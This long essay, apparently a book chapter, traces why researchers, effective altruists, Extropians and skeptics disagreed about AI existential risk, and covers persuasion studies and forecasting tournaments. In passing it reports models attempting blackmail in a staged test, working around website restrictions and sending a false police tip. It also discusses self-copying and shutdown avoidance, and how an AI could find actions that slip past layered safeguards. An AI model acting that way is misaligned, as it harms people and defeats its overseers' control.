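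Krueger had assumed that human-like AI was at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks and cut his estimate to a couple of decades. He started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He expected to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. A few did look forward to it, but most had not thought about it. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would "eat the earth" and that what came after was hard to predict, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

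Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject hard to avoid. Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers found the press coverage ignorant and annoying, and that Bengio said people "read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the fears, then posted the interview to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter.

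Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the institute's list of research priorities understated the urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He quoted its passage on instrumental convergence and added that nobody had worked out how to make a reliable off switch for an intelligent agent. But he thought politics mattered even more than research, because competition would push companies and countries to use powerful AI whatever the long-term risk. The thread had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

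Krueger has published his own opening message but not Bengio's answers. The argument he remembers best is one Bengio made in person, that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks brain size is enough for superintelligence, but Krueger's message had not mentioned size. Like Karnofsky, who was asking machine-learning researchers in San Francisco the same question at about this time, Krueger looked for the experts' unstated rebuttal and concluded that they did not have one.

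### Bengio's explanation

Bengio changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only years or a few decades. He also said that nobody yet knew how to make such a system reliably do what people want. He had come across the arguments for danger years before but had not taken them seriously enough, partly, he has said, because researchers naturally want to feel good about their own work. Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, also said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

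Krueger had given Bengio most of the argument that later persuaded him in 2015, but Bengio saw little reason to act on a danger that might be centuries away. His reversal is therefore good evidence that AI was progressing faster than one of its inventors had expected. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, since training neural networks for thirty years does not make anybody an expert on that, and LeCun, who has much the same expertise, is still unconvinced.

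On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which Krueger says he initiated. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

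In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but does not act or have goals of its own. This is close to the tool AI that Karnofsky recommended in 2012 and later came to doubt. Bengio hopes to use it partly as a guard on other companies' agents, which is an answer to the objection that people will build agents anyway.

### Effective altruists who admit the forecasts were right

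In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruist conference expecting to hear about malaria nets and caged hens. Most of the people he talked to wanted to discuss AI, and the main panel included Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. He complained in *Vox* that a movement that could do enormous good for poor people and animals was getting distracted by a technology that did not exist.

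Eleven years later Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. Three of the people he met there had already committed their careers to AI or soon would. Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic and more or less created the study of what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell shaped the character of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris started Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Matthews had a stake in the matter by the time he wrote this, because he worked for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), still a large funder of AI safety.

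He said his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would soon matter enormously, not failing to share anyone's exact view of the danger. In 2015 he had reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have less reason to try. He had also thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and distrusted anything that required several leaps of imagination. He still finds it hard to believe in economic growth of 30% a year, but he will listen to someone who predicts it.

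Matthews now trusts the people who predicted all this "much, much more". That seems right when it comes to the speed of AI progress. He points out that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from this community, made very accurate predictions about 2025 at the end of 2024, and that their main error was underestimating how much AI companies would earn. But a good record on progress only partly justifies trusting their predictions about danger. Nobody has been able to score a forecast about what a superintelligence will do, and Matthews mentions that the Extropians, who used the same kind of reasoning, got many other things badly wrong.

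His post started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader, who admitted not wanting "the ego hit" of having been wrong about AI safety, asked what the movement had changed. This reader argued that films had spread the idea of murderous machines decades before, and that companies would have studied their models' insides anyway because customers do not like a black box. Another reader had considered AI a "nothingburger" and had thought a report's forecast of AGI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic. This reader called the forecasters' success a huge reason to think again, but said that whether they had reduced the danger was "a different debate". A third suggested that the early warnings might have done harm by getting the founders of AI companies interested.

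Members of the forum also still disagree about progress. One, who had been criticising the forum's views on AI since at least 2018, was still arguing in 2025 that there was no good case for expecting human-level AI by 2030. Some people who accept the danger disliked the latest book about it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more up to date and easier to read than their earlier writing, but "significantly less coherent".

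Scott Alexander has argued for taking the danger seriously since at least 2015. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He is more afraid of AGI than Goertzel but expects it later than Goertzel, who predicts it will arrive around 2029 and wants to hurry its development.

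### Aaronson in the middle

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a blog post in 2008 called "The Singularity Is Far". He accepted that people might have superintelligent machines in a century, but he thought this was less likely than his fellow nerds believed and did not excuse neglecting war, poverty and climate change.

In 2022 Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, where he designed a way to mark a language model's writing so that a computer could recognise it later. That November he divided AI safety researchers, half jokingly, into Orthodox and Reform. The Orthodox feared a single catastrophe that would come with little warning. Reform researchers, with whom he sympathised, also worried about people misusing AI, and wanted to work on problems where an experiment could prove them wrong. In March 2023 he put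 the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

Aaronson had therefore come to accept that the subject deserved years of his own work, but not that disaster was likely. In February 2026 he invited readers of his blog to a talk by Soares in Austin, followed by what he was sure would be "an extremely lively Q&A" (Aaronson 2026). The invitation shows that he thinks the case is worth hearing, but not that he agrees with the book's title.

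### The Extropians meet again

In January 2026 four former regulars of the Extropians list argued about AI in an online meeting run by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. In *AI and Human Change*, the organiser, Vita-More (2025), promised an unscripted conversation among "four longtime friends with different views": herself, her husband Max More, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and Yudkowsky.

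Yudkowsky changed sides more than any of the others. Goertzel told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that many members of the old list expected slightly improved humans to stay in charge, while he, Yudkowsky and perhaps a tenth of the list thought that human minds were nowhere near the limit of intelligence. In those days Yudkowsky wanted to build a greater mind as soon as possible. By 2026 he was calling for a worldwide halt.

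According to Stellar Moments' summary of the recording, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence, not only a language model, would kill everyone if its makers built it as a black box, a system whose workings they cannot follow. His plan for Friendly AI had been to write a clean design from scratch, but the field went straight to black boxes. Watching how people handled them made him doubt that people could manage even a transparent design. He said that studying a network's insides would not be enough, because it was like playing against an alien whose mind you can read but who is cleverer than you and still improving.

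More defended the proactionary principle, his rule that people should weigh what they lose by not using a technology as carefully as what they lose by using it. He argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AGI might be able to stop that. Goertzel made the same argument about his grandmother, and in both cases it supports hurrying only if the risk of extinction is low. More also feared that the only way to stop AI would be a worldwide authoritarian government. He asked why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, should all end up hostile to people.

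This reverses a dispute from the 1990s. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected superintelligences either to make the same choices or to agree that some choices were wrong. More now asks why they would agree on anything so bad. Yudkowsky answers that they don't have to agree. An AI might have a thousand different goals, but if none of them is about your welfare, you are no better off than with the paperclip maker. He compares this to Bill Gates, who wants many things, but not to give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply to the idea that variety alone makes AIs safe, but it does not show that companies will fail to give an AI any concern for people at all, which is what More needed to be convinced of.

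Sandberg preferred to rely on several imperfect safeguards at once, which safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model because each slice has holes in different places. If four independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, all four will miss only one in 10,000. But an AI that attempts 10,000 dangerous actions then has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a clever one would look for actions that all four miss. Sandberg conceded that layered safeguards eventually fail, and asked whether people could add layers quickly enough. He was uneasy because, he said, he had come alarmingly close to making a bioweapon with a language model's help.

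He also offered an unusual reason for hope. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, much as the paperclip maker favours paperclips, yet it produced people who use contraception and write music. Perhaps AI will also become much richer than its makers intended. That would be good news for anyone who cares mainly about humanity's successors. But people take the place of natural selection in this analogy, so it also suggests that AI could stop doing what people want.

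Vita-More asked for "bilateral alignment", in which people and machines would each take some account of the other's preferences. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) quotes her telling the other three that they were all good people who had known one another for decades, and adding, "We're not aligned." Friends can safely differ, however, because none of them can overpower the rest.

The change from the 1990s was most obvious in discussions of politics. The old list leaned libertarian, but Yudkowsky now described a treaty under which the United States and China would agree not to build superintelligence and would bomb the data centres of any country that did, such as North Korea. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people believe, but noted that AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, whereas a country that wants nuclear weapons needs huge plants that its rivals can see.

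Yudkowsky kept one transhumanist hope. He would trust a hundred uploaded and "extremely paranoid" humans to improve one member of the group, check the result and continue carefully. He argued that many people start out friendly, and that you can tell whether they are still friendly after being made smarter.

Yudkowsky said that the four of them disagreed about predictions, not values, and that seems accurate. More wrote about the same questions in 2025 in his *Extropic Thoughts* essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". Yudkowsky has had a similar argument with the computer scientist Mark Miller. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour conversation about superintelligence, is subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions".

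### Goertzel and Hanson hold firm

In October 2025, Goertzel answered Yudkowsky and Soares in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he said made largely the same argument as his 2010 post about the "Scary Idea". He still objected to the leap from possible to near-certain disaster and to the talk of random minds. He added some newer evidence for his conclusion that intelligence and values are linked in practice, citing mammals, which are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and language models, whose values people can influence through training.

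The comparison with mammals is weak. Mammals feed their young and many live in groups, which favours the evolution of affection regardless of intelligence. The point about training is better, but the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a little training can also make a model much nastier.

When Shapira interviewed him in May 2026, Goertzel was more candid about what he hadn't proved. He had a fairly rigorous argument that a suitably designed AGI would stay compassionate as it improved itself, if it started out compassionate. He had also tried to convince himself that a nasty AGI would become kind, and "haven't quite managed to yet". He still called the orthogonality thesis dishonest. He granted that somebody could in principle attach a stupid goal to a brilliant mind, but argued that what matters is which combinations people are likely to build. Armstrong's proof that such minds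 are possible doesn't show how likely people are to build them, so Goertzel's complaint is fair as an objection to relying on the thesis alone.

When asked for the probability of doom, he picked "π percent" because he did not think anyone could estimate it rationally. He agreed that a superintelligence could kill everybody, and added that a less intelligent AI could too if somebody connected buggy code to the world's weapons. He worried most about the period just after the first human-level AGI. He expected that period to last only a year or two, and feared that Trump, Xi and Putin might each control a machine and race to improve it.

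Shapira then offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would double the speed of everyone's research. Goertzel said he would turn it up, since he expected his own group to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government did. His optimism depends heavily on who builds AGI first. He said the leading companies' language models lack the design AGI needs, but those companies had far more money and computing power than he did. Someone who expected them to win could accept most of his reasoning and still want to turn the dial down.

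Some of the old Extropians agree with Goertzel. John Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, wrote to a successor of the Extropians list that he remembered both Goertzel and Yudkowsky from the late 1990s and sided with Goertzel. In the same message he reported, with delight rather than alarm, that Anthropic's newest model could work on a programming project for 30 hours, when its best model in May had managed seven.

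Hanson still disputes the idea of a sudden takeover by one machine. In 2023 he argued that such a disaster would require a technology that advances in big jumps, improves many kinds of abilities and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considered each of these rare, and all three together rarer still. He also thought that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would notice if its values changed radically. That claim now looks weaker, since Anthropic took two months to detect and report one false tip that its model had sent to the police.

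About ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said in an Info-Tech interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that AIs would eventually run the world and that everyone else would be "at their mercy". He thinks history makes this a fairly safe prediction, because farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers. He does not much mind if the future abandons his culture and values. He wants civilisation to grow, and its members to find their lives about as worthwhile as people always have. In his book, those members are mostly copies of human brains running on computers. He has recently come to fear that this future will take longer to arrive than he had hoped.

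Yudkowsky's remark about predictions does not apply here, because he and Hanson could agree that machines will displace humanity and still disagree about whether that is a catastrophe. Hanson's judgment depends a good deal on whether the machines have lives worth living, whereas More wants the people now alive to survive. Even if Hanson is relaxed about AI, he does not promise that anyone's grandchildren will be in charge or even alive.

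### Skeptics and silence

Organised skeptics have changed their minds least, judging by their public statements. The seven reasons for doubt that Shermer gave in 2024 all predated ChatGPT. Daniel Dennett, who had called the singularity an urban legend, became much more alarmed about AI before he died in 2024, but no more afraid of superintelligence. In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic* he returned to another of his worries, "counterfeit people", or programs that pass for human. He thought they could destroy human freedom by destroying trust, and wanted severe penalties for companies that made them.

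Pigliucci called the Singularity "borderline pseudoscience" in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. That remark and the early writing of Steven Novella, the neurologist who hosts the podcast *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, can't show what either man thinks of the AI of 2026. People also go quiet for reasons unrelated to the argument. The critic in RationalWiki's story took down most of his posts because the quarrel was damaging his health, which is not evidence that he came to agree with Yudkowsky.

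### Granting the capability and disputing the consequences

The most developed recent alternative comes from people who accept what AI can do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, whose effects would take decades to spread. On 10 November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani set out a newer position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would end in superintelligence. They expect the pace of change in society to depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can adapt.

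They also see a widening gap between how well AI does when a computer can check the answer and how well it does when nobody can say exactly what a good answer is. This could be reassuring, because planning to take control of a country is extremely open-ended work, and a machine cannot practise it a million times and learn from the score. An AI might therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer can check a proof, and still be bad at taking over a country. The gap is less reassuring about hacking, where a program can see at once whether it has broken in, and it would no longer be reassuring if a company learned to train models well on open-ended work.

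They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better protection against hackers and epidemics would be useful whether the attacker is a criminal or a machine, so Sandberg and most of the effective altruists could support it. Yudkowsky could agree that it would help against today's systems, but he would still want companies to stop before they build one clever enough to get past every defence.

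## What explains the split

Hanson, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all expect machines to surpass people, and they know one another's arguments well, yet they have disagreed for many years about what would follow. Whole communities also split over essays that anyone could read for free. People usually offer one of five explanations: one side had better arguments, each side believed what suited its hopes and identity, the messengers put people off, money and institutions shaped opinion, or people had to see working AI before they could be persuaded. Each explanation makes a different prediction about who would have accepted the risk argument.

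### Four essays and a control

If the quality of the arguments explains the split, better essays should persuade more readers, and people who study both sides should move closer together. In 2016, Scott Alexander tested the effect of essays on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. He invited everybody to take part in the *AI Persuasion Experiment*, and "especially especially people who think it's stupid or don't care about it".

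About 3,000 people took part. The last digit of their birth dates determined which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk: a long illustrated piece from Tim Urban's popular blog *Wait But Why*, a draft of Alexander's own answers to common questions, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The control group read an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. Of all readers, 70% said they had finished the essay.

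Alexander had chosen his main question beforehand, which asked participants to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the average answer rose by 0.5 points. The four AI essays did significantly better than the control, but the differences among them were small enough to be due to chance. When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

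He also asked about separate steps of the argument.

| How likely is it, from 1 to 10? | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
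| A hostile superintelligence defeats humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers had more doubts about near-term AI and a fast takeoff than about the later steps of the argument. Alexander found this encouraging, since the argument doesn't strictly depend on either. He was right about the logic, but people have much less reason to act now on a danger that is a century away and arrives slowly. Readers who mainly doubted the date have also seen a good deal of new evidence since 2016.

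The audience was unusually friendly. Most participants liked Alexander's writing, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. Participants could also usually tell what he hoped to find. One commenter suspected that some were being polite, and asked whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved than you" ran the study. Alexander replied that some control readers had not noticed they were controls, and had asked him what their essay had to do with AI. He had also asked only half the sample for their views beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar answers, though people who had given no earlier number could still have been polite.

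Another commenter calculated that each of the AI essays had persuaded between 62% and 64% of its readers, while the essay about simulations had persuaded 50%. If those figures are right, answering the questions twice was enough to change many people's answers, and the essays themselves had only a modest effect.

Of the 3,627 people who answered the first survey, 2,347 answered the second, a loss of 35%. This dropout could make the effect look more durable than it was, if people who had stopped caring about AI were less likely to come back. It can't explain the original rise, which happened in one sitting.

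The essays differed a great deal. Cantor estimated that his was about a fifth as long as the others. Some readers called it dry, while others complained that Urban's graphs had no units on their axes. One commenter concluded that logic played no part in the results, and that reading anything about AI risk simply brought the danger to mind. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that readers responded to an argument all four essays shared. To tell the two explanations apart, Alexander would have needed a group that read a deliberately bad argument for the same conclusion.

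A later study suggests that the argument persuades people mainly when they first hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after Soares gave a 13-minute talk and answered objections for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. The respondents had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Even so, none of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

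### Eight weeks of disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, gave people much longer to persuade one another. From June to October 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other dangers, and offered money for persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

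One possible reason for the split is that participants barely talked to each other. Some who later commented on Astral Codex Ten described thin discussions, and one said that only about a third of the group had joined in. A biologist in the tournament had alarming ideas about engineered diseases but could not convince the superforecasters, partly because the rules restricted the sharing of dangerous information. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists were also unrepresentative of their professions, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup.

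The numbers may be unreliable. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the researchers asked for odds, such as one in so many, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. That seems likely, but the effect on them could still be large.

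In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and a single subject, the danger from AI. Eleven participants were worried about it and eleven, including nine superforecasters, were doubtful. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The median doubter put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute's report, is the source of the medians below.

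| Question | Worried group | Doubters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question (at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

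The doubters put the chance of powerful AI arriving this century at 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. Assuming that the catastrophe requires powerful AI, the worried group's median forecasts imply about a 23% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists (0.20 / 0.88), while the doubters' imply about one in 750 (0.0012 / 0.90). Dividing one median by another is crude, but it shows that almost none of this disagreement was about whether powerful AI would arrive.

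The institute tested several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was not the cause, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap.

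They did disagree about how the world usually works. The doubters assumed that it changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, as Tallinn had in 2011. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several steps. A reader of the results suggested that this was unavoidable, because anybody who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another answered that this did not help the worried group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both points seem right to me, but they do little to settle the disagreement.

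By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the outcomes on four measures of progress an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. But across all the questions checked, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast the short term well were about as worried about the long term as those who forecast it badly. The specialists' better record on AI progress is therefore little evidence that they are right about extinction.

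### Why argument settles so little

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously but doubts that arguments will change many minds. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, compared the dispute with time dilation, the discovery that moving clocks run slow. As a teenager he thought the idea obviously wrong until the facts forced him to accept it, and physicists had settled the question remarkably quickly. Nothing comparable has forced AI researchers to agree, and Nielsen gave three reasons why it is hard to make a strong case:

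- The most convincing argument would describe a route to extinction in detail, but a detailed description is also a set of instructions. The tournament's biologist had this problem.
- A really convincing argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would fail.
- If a person can describe the whole route, it does not require superhuman intelligence. A sceptic can then say that the plan has little to do with superintelligence.

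Nielsen thought the arguments against the danger were weak too, and that people therefore fall back on "vibe and tribe". He thought this was often sensible, given how poor the evidence was. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

His account explains why nobody has a proof, but not why people with the same weak evidence reached opposite conclusions. It also applies less well to parts of the argument that researchers can now test, such as whether a model will work around a restriction.

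### Hopes, identity and views of history

Many transhumanists were counting on AI to defeat ageing, but they disagreed about its dangers. Someone who expects a good superintelligence to abolish death has a reason to hurry, but also a strong reason not to ruin the only chance of getting one. More and Goertzel played down the dangers and argued that delay would cost lives. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who came from the same movement and had many of the same hopes, warned of the dangers. The donor who answered Kruel in 2010 supported the Singularity Institute partly out of a wish to be rescued from death.

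Identity explains the reaction of organised skeptics somewhat better. Their movement existed to keep pseudoscience out of science, and a small group that predicted the end of the world and asked for donations looked like pseudoscience. Yet most LessWrong members were atheists who also prided themselves on resisting nonsense. The two communities disagreed about method. Skeptics wanted evidence before they took an extraordinary claim seriously, while LessWrong had taught its readers to follow an argument and estimate a probability. The skeptics' rule works very well against astrology, which has had centuries to produce evidence, but less well for a machine that nobody has built yet.

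Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, offered a better explanation than hope or group loyalty. They divided people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and argued that the two camps mostly disagree about history rather than technology. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, think it likely. Three questions separate the camps:

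- Can intelligence exist without biology?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Does technological progress keep accelerating, or does it level off?

Pigliucci's doubts were largely about biology, and Szabo expected every exponential curve to flatten. The doubters in the 2023 study accepted the prospect of powerful AI but thought the world changes slowly. None of these beliefs comes from knowing how an AI program works, which helps explain why computer scientists disagree about them as much as anyone.

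A theory of history can also lead people to conclusions their evidence doesn't support. Fisher and Severini give the example of Henry Adams, an American historian who saw coal output doubling at a regular rate and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The growth in coal output was not good evidence for this prediction, even if an admirer might call it a good guess about AI.

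Their account deliberately leaves aside whether AI would help or harm people, so it can't explain why Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who both expected a transformation, felt so differently about it. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that the difference between optimists and pessimists is mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". That may be true of Hinton, but Yudkowsky remembers going from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism after finding a mistake in his own reasoning.

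### Tone and credentials

If the split came from who was making the argument, the same argument should persuade more people when someone more respectable makes it. The response of effective altruists fits this fairly well, since many took the danger more seriously after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed with him. Some believers probably also put people off, such as the readers who compared Goertzel's research to the Holocaust.

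The credentials of the people making the argument do not fully explain the split. LessWrong accepted the argument from Yudkowsky, who had never attended college. Pigliucci was very rude about Chalmers, even though Chalmers was a professor and one of the best-known philosophers in the world. Shermer still rejected the argument in 2024, after Hinton and Bengio had endorsed it.

Alexander's experiment offers a little more evidence. Cantor wrote in an academic style and relied on the names of Russell and Bostrom because he wanted to avoid an "are you, like, a crazy person" response. His essay did no better than the others. One reader said the famous names had put her off because an outsider can't tell whether a writer has picked the few experts who agree. But the essays appeared without their authors' names, so the experiment tested style and not the reputation of the person speaking. Respectable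 messengers seem to have persuaded people to consider the argument more often than to accept it.

### Money and institutions

A social explanation is that people came to believe in the danger because a growing network rewarded that belief. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how that network produces and spreads its beliefs through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

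They illustrated the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use AI responsibly. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums where people discuss how to do the most good, and decides to work on AI risk. After joining a company that builds language models, the student spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. At every stage, the people who provide the arguments also provide friendship, advice or a career. The student could still weigh the evidence honestly, but would have a lot to lose by deciding that it was weak.

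Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by developing their ideas outside the universities, people worried about AI escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. One such strength is that a journal, though it can be slow and conservative, might send a paper to a reviewer who thinks the whole subject is silly.

The order of events counts against money as the original cause. LessWrong took up the argument when the Singularity Institute was tiny and there were almost no jobs in AI safety. Goertzel received money from the institute but rejected its central claim. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the field through his FTX Future Fund, which closed later that year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues observed that the community remained strong. Money explains the community's growth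 after about 2015 much better than it explains why anyone believed the argument in 2010.

People who dismissed the danger had interests too. AI researchers remembered that unmet promises had led to funding cuts, as in Britain after a damning government-commissioned report in 1973, so talk of superintelligence could embarrass the whole field. Companies that sell AI have a reason to call it safe, yet the heads of several leading companies signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The investor Marc Andreessen attributes some executives' warnings to self-interest too, saying they want regulations that would keep out competitors. If self-interest can explain both warnings and reassurances, it doesn't help much in predicting which a company will give.

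The social explanation also does not show that the beliefs are false. Climate scientists, too, have conferences, grants, friends and careers that depend on their subject. Ahmed and colleagues' work is most useful as a warning about treating the number of people who accept the argument as evidence for it, since people who learned it from the same books and forums have not judged it independently.

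### Exposure to working AI

Perhaps people had to see AI improve before they accepted the argument. If so, concern should have risen after 2022, especially among those who know the systems best. Bengio and Matthews fit this explanation well, because each had doubted that powerful AI would come soon and changed his mind when AI improved. The explanation fails for LessWrong, whose members accepted the argument when there was almost nothing to see.

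Knowing the technology well does not reliably make people worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning. They rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning strong agreement. Engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The answers clustered into two views. Some people, like Karnofsky in 2012, saw AI as a controllable tool, one its owners could always switch off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself.

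Many of the specialists did not know the argument they were judging. Field found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned tended to know least about such ideas. Alexander had also found a correlation of 0.47 between knowledge of AI risk and concern about it. These findings are weak evidence that the arguments are good and critics just haven't read them, because people who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Most of Field's safety researchers also came from a single AI safety fellowship, and only about one in ten people answered Field's invitation.

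The doubters in the 2023 study had read the arguments and were still unconvinced a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They said that theory did little to persuade them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Since then, models have attempted blackmail in a staged test and worked around restrictions on real websites. Both are closer to what the doubters asked for than anything they could see in early 2023, though neither comes close to a takeover.

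None of the five explanations fits every community. Most of the original split seems to come from people's assumptions about the pace of change and how far they trusted a long argument. Their friends then made those assumptions easier to keep. The arrival of working AI mainly changed the minds of people whose chief objection had been that it was impossible or far away.

### Gaps in the record

Any explanation of the split depends on the writing that has survived. Roko and the critic in RationalWiki's story removed much of their writing, few of the skeptics' forum threads are easy to find, and Krueger has not published Bengio's side of their argument in Montreal. LessWrong's members wrote a great deal and kept most of it online, so historians can follow their reasoning far more closely than that of people who disagreed with them.

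The surveys have a similar bias, because their participants chose to take part. Someone who came across the argument in 2010, considered it briefly and was unconvinced probably never filled in a census or joined a forecasting tournament. Nobody asked people like that for their reasons, though they may have been the largest group.

Many of the best accounts also come from people who feel that events have proved them right. Krueger described his lonely years among complacent researchers after many of them had come to agree with him. Matthews wrote about his mistake while working for a funder of AI safety. Their accounts may be accurate, but someone who worried in 2013 and later decided the argument was nonsense has less reason to write about it. The forecasting tournament is valuable partly because its participants gave their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, so hindsight cannot alter them.
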